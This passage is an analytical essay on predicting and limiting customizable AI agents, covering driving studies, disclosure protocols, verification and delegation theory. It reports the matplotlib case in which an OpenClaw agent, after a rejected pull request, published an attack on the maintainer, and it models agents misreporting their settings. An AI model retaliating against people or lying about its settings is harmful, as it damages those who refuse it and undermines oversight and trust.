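Researchers can show one agent another's settings in an experiment, but elsewhere people often deal with agents whose settings they cannot look up. Scott Shambaugh describes his experience of this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts from February 2026.

### The matplotlib incident

Shambaugh, the volunteer mentioned earlier, helps maintain matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task that Shambaugh had written up as practice for beginners. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes the project's policy, which requires that any new code involve a person who can show they understand it. Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent then researched him and published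 an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. It later posted an apology.

Shambaugh knew before the attack that he was dealing with an AI agent. Willison (2026) notes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the agent's profile displayed crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. The agent's blog was public, and so was OpenClaw's default persona file, which included advice to have opinions and be resourceful before asking. But Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent, what its own persona file contained, or whether anyone checked its posts before they appeared.

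The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which opened by describing the agent as "a scientific programming God". Later lines instructed the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information and allowed everything else.

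The attack fits these lines in hindsight, but the file would have been a poor basis for predicting it. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent also submitted code to other projects, and he reports no other attack. If, hypothetically, agents with files like this one retaliated after one refusal in 100, and other agents after one in 1,000, the file would be a serious warning because it would mean ten times the risk. But someone who read it and predicted no attack after a refusal would still be right 99% of the time.

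Settings outside the file probably mattered too. The operator had told the agent to blog often and to answer comments by itself, with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". If the operator had required approval for every post, an agent with the same persona could have written the attack but not published it. The operator also switched between models from several providers, which may have behaved differently with the same persona.

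Shambaugh warns that the file "may be completely made up". The agent published a copy that matches it except for the last several lines, which are missing. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and about free speech had appeared, since an OpenClaw agent can edit its own persona file.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. In either of the last two cases, the file would explain little. Activity records give these estimates some support. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch.

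### Inferring settings from behavior

An outsider who can't see a setting may be able to work it out from what the agent does. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, did this for human drivers. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward. They express it as an angle φ:

value of an action = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

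An egoistic driver, at 0°, counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs their own reward and the other person's equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose a driver can brake to let an oncoming car turn left. Braking lowers the driver's payoff by 1 and raises the other car's by 2, so it is worthwhile to the driver if 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which requires an angle φ above about 27°. If the other car would gain only 0.5, the angle has to be above about 63°. A prosocial driver would therefore brake in the first case but not the second. An observer who sees the driver brake learns only that the angle is above a threshold, and must know the payoffs to calculate that threshold.

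Schwarting and colleagues had a program predict how a car would move for each of many candidate angles, then choose the angle whose prediction best matched the car's actual movement. They tested this on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101.

| How the program predicted the cars' movements | Squared error, relative to the first method |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
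| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the fixed angle that fits that merge best | 0.821 |
| The program keeps re-estimating each driver's angle | 0.753 |

The last method reduced the squared error by 25%, or about 13% in distance. Some of that gain came from modeling how the drivers responded to each other. Estimating the angles cut the squared error by 20% compared with the model in which everyone is egoistic.

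However, the estimated angles were not stable traits and could change within seconds. In one merge, a driver looked egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five while making room for the other car, and egoistic again afterward. The angle may partly describe what the driver was doing at that moment. A user's setting might stay the same for months, which should make it easier to estimate unless the agent's behavior varies with its circumstances as much as the driver's did.

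Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Two-stage Based Social Preference Recognition in Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving System*, tested how useful such estimates are in simulated cars with different angles, which stayed fixed throughout each run. Cars merged successfully 69% of the time with a method that did not use the others' angles, 82% when they estimated the angles, and 83% when they knew them. At a bottleneck, the success rates were 80%, 82% and 83%. Estimating the angles therefore worked almost as well as knowing them. But the method without the angles also differed in other ways, and the estimator had learned from thousands of examples labeled with the true angles, which Ben does not have for the agents he meets.

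In both studies, estimates were worse when cars had little effect on each other. Ana's agent may readily change rooms when a dozen are free, but that is weak evidence of what it will do when only one is left. Shambaugh had even less evidence, because the agent's first revealing act after his refusal was to attack him.

### Actions that reveal an aim

An agent can make its goal easier to infer by choosing actions that reveal it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly. Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two side-by-side cups. A straight path is predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. If the robot swings its arm wide to the left, an observer learns the goal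 sooner, although the path is less efficient and less expected. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

The same happens with messages. Suppose half of all agents will settle for 14:00 and half will hold out for 10:00, and 90% of each kind open with "Are you free on Thursday?" That opening is predictable, but it doesn't help Ben tell which kind of agent he is dealing with. If 10% of the agents that will settle mention 14:00 in their first message, and only 1% of the others do, Ben can be 91% sure that an agent that mentions it will settle. Similarly, a driver can slow down purely to show that another driver can go first, an example from Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*.

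Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that people understood a robot's intent better when it exaggerated its motion within limits, but became confused and less confident when it went beyond them. An agent can also use an observer's expectations to mislead. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

### What an agent can declare

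The main standards that agents use to describe themselves to other programs cover little about the agents' aims. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card". The 2025 versions of the card list the agent's name, provider, skills and security requirements, along with a free-text description, but have no standard field for the user's priorities or for how readily the agent yields. Developers can add such a field as an extension, but it helps only other agents that support the same extension.

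Similarly, the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, let a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. These labels describe the tool, not the user's aims, and the specification warns programs not to trust them unless they trust the server that supplies them.

Identifiers let Ben recognize an agent he has dealt with before, and may lead him to the person responsible for it. MJ Rathbun had a stable account name, but nobody could trace it to the operator. Shambaugh therefore called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners. With such rules he would have had someone to contact, but he still would not have known what the agent would do. If users can change an agent's settings, its counterparts also need a way to know when the settings have changed, such as a version number.

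An agent can also give reasons for particular actions. If Ana's agent gave up a slot and said "you asked first," Ben's agent would learn that Ana's did so to follow a rule, not because it always gives way.

In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh tested Exanna, a method for choosing which reasons to give. They simulated 200 agents that decided whether to wear masks in a pandemic. Half valued only health, and half valued only freedom. Whenever two agents met, each explained its choice, and the other accepted the explanation if it would have made the same choice given those facts. Exanna agents shared a private fact only if it related to a value that one of the two held. Some of the other groups shared everything, and the rest shared all the facts in the rules behind their decisions.

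| | Share everything | Share full rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private facts withheld | 0% | about 0% | 25% |

Agents could therefore say less without losing acceptance, though acceptance rose only slightly and they still revealed three quarters of the private facts. The simulation leaves out the hardest part of Ben's problem, because every agent already knew the others' values and believed whatever they said.

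The Meaning Alignment Institute wants models to have values that people can read. It argues that a single word such as "helpfulness" is too vague, so it describes each value on a card that lists what to pay attention to in a certain kind of situation. Ben could learn more from such a card than from a preset's name, even about cases that no rule covers. The institute trained a small model to mark which value lay behind each part of an answer, and had 78 people evaluate its responses. The results were encouraging, but the institute says they are not conclusive. It adds that the stated values also have to guide what the model does, and says it does not yet know how to measure this reliably.

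### Why agents may misreport their settings

Agents can restore the predictability lost through hidden settings by disclosing those settings truthfully, but users can gain by having their agents lie. In the earlier game of chicken at a one-lane bridge, if one car goes ahead and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Each gets 1 if both yield and −9 if both go ahead.

Suppose 95% of cars always yield and 5% never do. If Ben believes a car's message that it never yields, he yields. A car that always yields can therefore raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by sending the message falsely, because both then yield. Its user could get 2 by also having it go ahead. Since every car gains by sending the message, Ben learns nothing from it. He expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 from going ahead and 0.95 from yielding, so he goes ahead, and he crashes if the car is one of the 5% that never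 yield.

A promise to yield is easier to believe because a car that never yields has no reason to make one. If it did, Ben would go ahead and they would crash. On a wide road, where both drivers only want to keep to the same side, neither has a reason to lie about which side it will take.

Agents can also gain from lying when compromise is possible. Suppose that, in the earlier model of lunch times, keeping to one's ideal time and arriving together have equal weight, and that Ana's ideal is 13:00 and Ben's is 12:00. If both agents report this honestly, she goes at 12:40 and he goes at 12:20, and each loses 400. If Ana's agent claims that her ideal is 14:00 and Ben's agent believes it, he goes at 12:40 and she goes at 12:50. Her loss falls to 100 and his rises to 850. If both agents exaggerate by an hour and both are believed, Ana and Ben meet at 12:30 and each loses 450. Each user therefore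 does better if their own agent exaggerates, whatever the other agent does, but when both agents exaggerate, both users lose more than if both had been honest.

### What verification can prove

Several methods can check parts of what an agent or its user declares. Each leaves something open.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Who issued it, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether it is true |
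| Proof of control over an account | That someone can post from the agent's account | Whether that person's story is true |
| Attestation | Which software and files a computer loaded | How the agent behaves with them |
| Audit | How the agent behaved in the tests | Other situations and later changes |
| Reputation | What an agent with this identity did before | Whether its settings are still the same |

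The operator of MJ Rathbun posted to the agent's blog. This was good evidence that the person ran the agent, but it did not show that the published SOUL.md was the one in use during the attack.

Attestation could have come closer to showing outsiders the agent's settings. A secure chip records a fingerprint of the software and files that a computer loads, and signs the record with a key that the computer's owner cannot extract. An outsider could then check which persona file the agent had started with. The check would not cover later instructions from the user, such as "respond how you want", unless the system recorded those too. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company would also have to confirm which model it used.

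The operator could more easily publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file in advance. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but if the operator released the file later, anyone could check that it matched. This would rule out a file invented after the attack, but not a decoy that the agent had never used.

An audit measures behavior directly, which matters more to outsiders than the wording of a file. But it can miss rare failures. If none of 300 refusals led to an attack, a true attack rate of almost 1% would still be plausible. The audit also becomes out of date once the user or the agent edits the persona file.

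Reputation works only if an agent can't easily abandon its identity. Shambaugh describes the agent as "ephemeral, editable" and easy to duplicate, so its operator could easily replace an identity that had a bad reputation. The public record of an agent's behavior can also be wrong. Ars Technica's report on the incident, which it later withdrew, contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

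Users can still gain from an unyielding setting even when verification is perfect. Suppose every car at the bridge has a verified setting, either unyielding or flexible. Flexible cars yield to unyielding ones and average 1 with each other. If a share *s* of cars is unyielding, an unyielding car averages 2(1 − *s*) − 9*s* and a flexible one averages 1 − *s*. Users gain by switching to the unyielding setting until *s* reaches 10%. At that point everyone averages 0.9, and 1% of meetings end in a crash.

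If the cars had no visible settings and each chose independently, each would go ahead 10% of the time in equilibrium. The average would again be 0.9, with a crash in 1% of meetings. Verification makes each car much easier to predict, but users are no better off once they have adjusted their settings to it.

### What disclosure costs the user

A declaration can reveal private information about the user. If Ana's agent explains that she can't move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, her colleagues learn more than they need to. Tzeng and colleagues give the example of an office worker who avoids masks because of eczema. She can tell a colleague who cares about health that the office is safe, without mentioning her skin.

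Ana's agent could likewise declare only that it will not move the meeting. Naming a preset would reveal less about her than publishing a free-text persona file, which may include facts about other people. Agents could also disclose more to some counterparts than to others, and Agent2Agent already allows a fuller card for those that have proved who they are. But even if Ana's agent declares nothing, a counterpart that deals with it repeatedly may still infer her priorities.

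Other people can also take advantage of an agent they know will yield. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* cites studies in which people who knew that automated cars avoided risk felt free to take advantage of them. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* suggests that pedestrians do this only if the time saved outweighs the disadvantages of breaking social rules. On that view, they should be less likely to step in front of a cautious car when police are enforcing the rules.

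Office agents that exploit each other may face no such penalty. If Ana's agent declares that it will always settle for 14:00, Ben's can ask for 10:00 every week. Ana then gets 2 each time, while taking turns would give each user an average of 2.5. She would do better with a rule that depends on what Ben's agent does, such as "I give way if you gave way last time". Ben can predict her agent just as well from this rule, and he loses his turn at 10:00 if he takes hers.

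## Choosing which settings to leave open and how far

Ana loses little from a rule that makes her agent and Ben's take turns at 10:00, because she could hardly do better with instructions of her own. She could lose much more from other limits. Before restricting a setting, a developer, employer or regulator needs some estimate of how much users gain from being able to change it.

### What users gain from tuning

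The largest experiment on matching agents to people comes from advertising. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, gave 1,258 Americans 40 minutes each to work with a GPT-4o agent on display ads for a think tank. Prompts made each agent high or low, at random, in five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants had answered a short questionnaire about the same traits. Another 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 ads.

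The worst match was an extravert with a conscientious agent. Making the agent conscientious lowered ratings by 0.39 standard deviations more for people at the top of the extraversion scale than for people at the bottom, a difference of a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. Conscientious people did worse with agreeable agents, and neurotic people did worse with conscientious ones. Some pairings helped; for example, extraverts wrote better text with extraverted agents. Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the ads on X, where better-rated ads did better. They estimate that an improvement of 0.39 standard deviations would raise the share of viewers who click by about 2.7%.

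So the right manner has some value, but users may not find it for themselves. Ju and Aral assigned the agents at random, and write that they could not fully predict the good pairings in advance. No single pairing had a statistically reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork, so someone with a badly matched agent might not notice. In the three worst pairings, the agents pushed back slightly less, which some people may like. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and trusted them more.

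The advertising experiment covers one task and one older model. Both researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. They co-founded a company that develops AI personalization technology, according to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026).

People also like being in control. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play a video game in which a person and an AI cook soup together. Players chose one partner's settings, such as whether to encourage it to deliver dishes. They could see but not change a second partner's settings, and could neither see nor change a third's. The table shows how much higher they rated the first two partners than the third on a 21-step scale, after adjusting for the team's score.

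| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings visible and chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the settings, while most of the gain in enjoyment came from choosing them. Ben is like a player who can see the settings but not change them. If the result carries over, disclosing the settings would give him most of the gain in predictability without taking any control from Ana. But the ratings measure only how predictable the partner felt. The game also had no third party like Ben, since the person who chose the settings was the only one who had to work with the resulting partner.

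On three of the five kitchen layouts, players tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people will give up performance for a more predictable partner.

The case for letting users tune an agent's aims as well as its manner rests more on argument than on experiments. In *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Sosebee (2026) wants each person to have an automated advocate. Sosebee quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who would give users "immense freedom to tune their agent". People judge almost any help by their own values, so an agent that knows those values should do nearly everything better. Sosebee also hopes that a society of such agents would organize itself and adapt quickly, with less central control.

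Limits also do the most harm to people with unusual needs. If Ana has to collect a child at 14:00, an agent that isn't allowed to hold out for 10:00 is much worse for her than for a colleague with a free afternoon, and no central rule-setter knows about the child.

Sosebee calls agents that fit individual values a "win-win technology". That is plausible for the user and the developer, but Ben could still lose. The argument is strongest for choices that mostly affect the user, such as what to read or which shops to avoid.

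### Proposals for limited customization

Most proposals for limiting customization aim to prevent harm or to settle who has the right to set the limits. Any improvement in agents' ability to predict each other is usually a side effect.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). Governments rule out some behavior for every model, providers add further restrictions, and users tailor the model within those limits. This would settle who can overrule whom, but other agents could learn from it only what an agent must never do.

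Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar layers. Operators, the companies and individuals who build products on Claude, can customize it within Anthropic's limits, and "users can further adjust Claude's behavior within the bounds that operators allow" (Askell and Carlsmith, *Claude's Constitution*). For example, an operator can stop users from changing the language Claude answers in, but can't direct Claude to manipulate users against their own interests.

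Ben would care more about the constitution's guidance on how Claude should treat people other than its user. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. It may withhold information but should basically never lie to anyone. If models reliably follow this, Ana can't have a Claude agent falsely claim that it never yields. Ben could then believe what the agent discloses, and Ana could still choose her own aims. But Ben would need to know that the agent runs on Claude, and Ana would be at a disadvantage against users whose agents do lie.

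Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and accept that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They favor rules where mistakes would be severe, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. How readily an agent yields can be a case of the second kind, because a counterpart that expects the agent to reconsider has a reason to keep pushing.

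OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The company's *Model Release Notes* list the order adopted in September 2025: root, system, developer, user, guideline. Users can override guidelines but not root rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a "relatively small set of non-overridable rules alongside a larger set of defaults". For example, users can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast, but they can't override the rule against helping with a bomb.

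In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised to let users customize the assistant as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists human intent, oversight, memory and personalization among the subjects on which the revision gives clearer guidance.

In September 2025, OpenAI also added principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope its user has agreed to, and should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. These principles give bystanders some protection, but they don't settle which agent should give way when two users' agents conflict.

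Agents could also share some values regardless of whom they work for. If a few restaurants have their agents post false reviews of competitors, the others have reason to do the same, until no agent can rely on reviews. A shared commitment to honesty would protect diners and, in the end, the restaurants too. But agents that share a value can still surprise each other. Two agents that both value fairness may disagree about whether it means taking turns with a meeting room or giving it to whoever needs it more.

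In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson, Amer and colleagues let users choose an agent's values above a common ethical floor. A user picks ready-made "creeds", such as rules for a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly the agent must follow each on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate program checks the agent's plans before the agent carries them out, for example after it has found a product but before it buys.

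This program reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% in benchmark tests, but those tests covered harmful requests and don't show whether a counterpart could tell an agent at level 3 from one at level 4. Watson and colleagues also built a prototype marketplace where users can copy and adapt each other's creeds, so two agents that declare the same creed may follow different versions of it.

The law is a ready-made baseline. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when users ask them to. Counterparts can look the law up, and it has more legitimacy than a company's own rules. But no statute covers when Ana's agent should give up a meeting room, and plenty of unreliable behavior is legal.

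Any baseline can also go out of date. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organizations measure how far their norms have drifted from their members' values. If the gap persists, the organization can revise the norm, or members can reconsider their priorities. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody yet knows how large a gap should trigger a change.

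| Proposal | Who sets the limits | Main aim | What a counterpart can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk's three tiers | Governments, then providers, then users | Preventing harm, legitimacy | Some behavior is always ruled out |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, then operators, then users | Safety and ethics | Honesty, if the model follows it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, then developers, then users | User freedom within safety limits | The hard rules, but not the defaults |
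| Shared values | Depends on the proposal | Preventing harm, sustaining cooperation | A common minimum |
| Creeds above a floor | Users, above a common floor | Fit with the user's values | The floor, and the creed if the agent discloses it |
| Obeying the law | Legislatures and courts | Legitimacy, preventing harm | Whatever the law specifies |
| Balancing values and norms | The organization and its members | Norms that members accept | Norms that are less likely to collapse |

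### How wide a range should be

Economic theory offers some guidance on how wide a permitted range should be. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström asked how a manager should limit a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different, when the manager can't reward good choices with money and can only decide which choices to permit. Someone who sets limits on tuning has much the same problem, because users know their own needs but others bear some of the consequences of their choices.

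Suppose the residents of an apartment building share one loading bay, and their agents reserve it for deliveries. Taking inconvenience to neighbors into account, the best length for a reservation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. Only the resident knows the best length for a particular delivery. Residents ignore the inconvenience to neighbors, so they ask for 12 minutes more than the best length. The loss is the square of the difference between the reserved length and the best length.

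With free choice, every reservation is 12 minutes too long, and the loss is 144. Fixing all reservations at 30 minutes raises the average loss to 300. With a cap, users who want less than the maximum still reserve 12 minutes too much, and everyone else reserves the maximum.

The best cap equals the average best length among the deliveries it restricts. A cap of 48 minutes restricts deliveries whose best lengths are between 36 and 60 minutes, and those lengths average 48 minutes. This cap reduces the loss to about 106.

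If users add *b* minutes, where *b* is at most 30, the best cap is 60 − *b* minutes, and *b*/30 of reservations are at the cap.

| Minutes users add | Loss with free choice | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Reservations at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 54 minutes | 31 | 20% |
| 12 | 144 | 48 minutes | 106 | 40% |
| 24 | 576 | 36 minutes | 269 | 80% |
| 30 | 900 | 30 minutes | 300 | 100% |

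A cap achieves little when users' interests are close to everyone else's, so it should be loose. Once users add 30 minutes or more, the building may as well fix the length for everyone.

Letting users choose any value within a single range isn't always best. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek give conditions under which it is, and show that these hold if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise the best set of options can have gaps, so that a user may choose a low or a high value but nothing in between. Presets also have gaps, but the reason is that counterparts can learn three options more easily than sixty.

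In the loading-bay model, each reservation does the same harm whatever other people choose. When people gain by choosing the same thing, a rule-setter must also decide whether to set one standard or several. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this trade-off in *Standardization and Variety* (1986).

An invented example shows how free choice can go wrong in either direction. Suppose 60% of residents prefer to rearrange deliveries by text message and 40% by shared calendar. Each resident's payoff is the share of residents who use the same method, plus *d* for using their own favorite. If everyone texts, the average payoff is 1 + 0.6*d*. If everyone uses their favorite, it is 0.6² + 0.4² + *d*, or 0.52 + *d*. A texting standard gives a higher average payoff when *d* is below 1.2.

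Residents who start out divided may never reach that standard. A calendar user gets 0.4 + *d* by staying and 0.6 by switching to text, and so stays if *d* is above 0.2. If *d* is between 0.2 and 1.2, free choice can leave the building with too much variety.

Now suppose everyone has settled on the calendar, which gives an average of 1 + 0.4*d*. Variety would be better if *d* is above 0.8, but nobody gains by being the only one to leave unless *d* is above 1. When *d* is between 0.8 and 1, the building is too uniform. You can't tell from the pattern of use alone whether either mistake has occurred, because that also depends on how strongly people prefer their favorites.

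### A procedure for choosing limits

None of the proposals specifies which settings to restrict or by how much. The following procedure draws on the earlier evidence about conventions, traffic and language models.

1. **List the settings.** Include free-text instructions, permissions and learned preferences, since users can get around a restricted slider by writing a sentence.
2. **Mark those on which counterparts rely.** A setting belongs on this shorter list if changing it alters a decision that somebody else has to anticipate. The tester has to measure this, because labels are unreliable. In the simulated fleet of cars, target speed mattered far more than politeness.
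3. **Choose the mildest limit that works** for each marked setting, using the table below.
4. **Choose the default.** If 80% of users keep it, 64% of meetings are between two agents with the default, so it has to work well with a copy of itself. A popular default also leaves counterparts less to guess.
5. **Test the result.** Pair the permitted settings with each other, count the clashes, and measure what users have lost. Also check that the model obeys the limit, because one that it ignores under pressure only misleads people. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests of this kind for OpenAI's own rules.
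6. **Revise.** One violation may be noise, while a pattern of them suggests that the limit no longer suits people. Ajmeri and colleagues also warn that people may fail to coordinate if norms change too quickly, so it makes sense to collect changes and introduce them for everyone on an announced date.

| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Leave the setting open | It doesn't affect decisions that others must anticipate, or their wrong guesses cost little |
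| Require disclosure | Others can adapt once they know, and users gain nothing by lying or by being known as difficult |
| Offer a few presets | Users' needs differ, and others have to learn what each option means |
| Cap the range | Harm grows toward one end, and moderate differences do little damage |
| Fix it | Users gain by being more extreme than others, or a single mismatch does severe harm |

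### Settings for a delivery agent

Suppose Ana also has an agent at home that orders goods, arranges deliveries with couriers' agents and reserves the building's loading bay. She can set its tone, its price limit, its punctuality and its readiness to yield. The punctuality setting represents how much she minds a missed delivery, and it determines how long the agent reserves the bay in case the courier is early or late.

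| Setting | Who relies on it | Choice | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Nobody, if tests confirm it | Leave open | Short and neutral |
| Price limit | Nobody, once the agent's offers are binding | Leave open and private | Ask Ana before paying more than usual |
| Punctuality | Couriers and neighbors | Three visible presets, with a cap | 30 minutes |
| Readiness to yield | Neighbors | Fix by a common rule | Same for everyone |

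**Tone.** The advertising experiment suggests that a good match between user and agent is useful, and an unexpected joke does a courier little harm. But warm agents in the negotiation competition reached more deals and gained less from them, so the developer should run the same negotiations with each tone and compare the concessions. If the concessions differ, the developer can have the agent decide what to offer before it words the message. Ana could then keep her cowboy or diplomat without changing what the agent concedes.

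**Price limit.** Suppose Ana would pay up to $12 for a delivery that usually costs $8. If her agent disclosed this limit, a courier could ask for $12, which would cost her money without helping anyone plan. The courier only needs to know that the agent will pay whatever price it accepts, and a rule that accepted offers are binding ensures this. The case for keeping her limit private would change if the building auctioned times at the bay, because the limit would then determine whether her neighbors got a slot. The building would have to decide whether the best times should go to whoever pays most.

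Punctuality affects neighbors because nobody else can use the bay while it is reserved. But residents have good reasons to differ on it, since one works from home and another has only one free hour a day. If the earlier estimate is right and users ask for about 12 minutes too much, the building should cap reservations at 48 minutes. Presets of 15, 30 and 45 minutes stay under that cap and fit into a timetable. The booking system shows everyone the length of each reservation, so nobody can misreport it. If a resident needs a full hour to receive bulky medical equipment, the manager can approve it without telling the neighbors why.

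Letting users choose works worst for the setting that controls how readily their agents yield. As with the cars at the one-lane bridge, users would gain from being known as unyielding, so disclosing the setting alone wouldn't help. The building can instead set a rule like the one for the meeting room. Whoever reserves the bay first keeps it, and the system picks at random if two requests arrive together.

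That rule hurts a resident who loses the toss when a freezer full of food is arriving in a heat wave. Suppose two residents want the same slot, which is worth 5 to a resident with an urgent delivery and 1 otherwise, and each resident's delivery is urgent 10% of the time. With a coin toss, the slot is worth an average of 1.4 to the winner. If an urgent delivery always beats an ordinary one, the average rises to 0.19 × 5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.76, since at least one delivery is urgent 19% of the time. But if residents can freely mark deliveries as urgent, they will all do it every time, and the average will fall back to 1.4.

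The building could let each resident claim urgency a few times a month. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that limiting how often people may make each claim can remove most of their reason to exaggerate, provided they face many similar decisions. Ana would then choose when to insist, but not how stubborn her agent is in general.

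### How limits go wrong

A cap on a harmless setting can look like a success because clashes are rare. Two signs of such a cap are that clashes were just as rare before it and that users write around it in free text. Supporters of free tuning can fairly object that these restrictions tend to stay forever because nobody has to justify them again. One answer is to give every limit an end date and, before that date, lift it for a random tenth of users and monitor both them and their counterparts. If nothing gets worse, the developer should widen the trial in steps rather than lift the limit for everyone at once, because conventions can break down suddenly once enough people depart from them.

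Users may also move to agents without limits. Anyone can install an open-source agent, and the people most likely to leave are probably those whose settings cause the most trouble. Suppose a limit cuts the clash rate between the agents it covers from 10% to 4% of meetings, but 20% of meetings with an unrestricted agent end in a clash. If 21% of users leave, 38% of meetings involve at least one unrestricted agent, and the overall clash rate returns to 10%. The developer could miss this if its records included only meetings between its own agents, where the clash rate would still be 4%.

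Putting the limit in the system the agents share solves much of this problem. If the loading bay's booking system enforces the 48-minute cap, an unrestricted agent gets 48 minutes like everyone else. Some settings can't be enforced this way, since no booking system can stop an agent from being rude or from lying in a private message. Limits inside the agent work best when users lose little by accepting them, and an agent may be more useful to its user if other people trust it.

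Sometimes nearly everyone chooses the highest value allowed, which isn't always a failure. In the bay model, when users ask for 12 minutes too much, the best cap puts 40% of reservations at the maximum. If 90% are at the maximum, either the cap is cutting off real needs or users are asking for far more than is good for everyone. Raising the cap for a random group helps show which. If most of the group settle a little above the old maximum, it was too low. If they all move to the new maximum, they are probably competing with each other, and a fixed rule would serve them better.

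The most serious objection is that limits impose one developer's values on everybody. A company that considers haggling rude might set its agents to accept the first reasonable price, which would work poorly where people expect to bargain. British and Japanese participants in the survey on driverless cars also differed in which mandates they would accept. Two warning signs are that users in some countries change the defaults or leave much more often than others, and that the same misjudgment appears in many places at once.

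Letting users tune settings freely doesn't fully answer this objection either, because the developer also chooses the defaults, and many people never change them. But a developer can restrict conduct toward other people and leave users' aims alone. For example, the rule "whoever reserves first keeps the bay" applies regardless of what anyone orders or why.

The people who share the bay can also choose the rule. One building might vote for first come, first served, and another might give priority to residents with disabilities. An agent would look up the local rule when it made a reservation. Other agents dealing with it would then need to know the building's rule, but not its user's values.

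A few limits, such as a ban on lying to counterparts, would still have to apply everywhere, and some users will reject even those. Developers can answer that a false claim harms someone who never agreed to it. This answer justifies far fewer restrictions than developers could impose, which is a good reason to keep the list of universal limits short.
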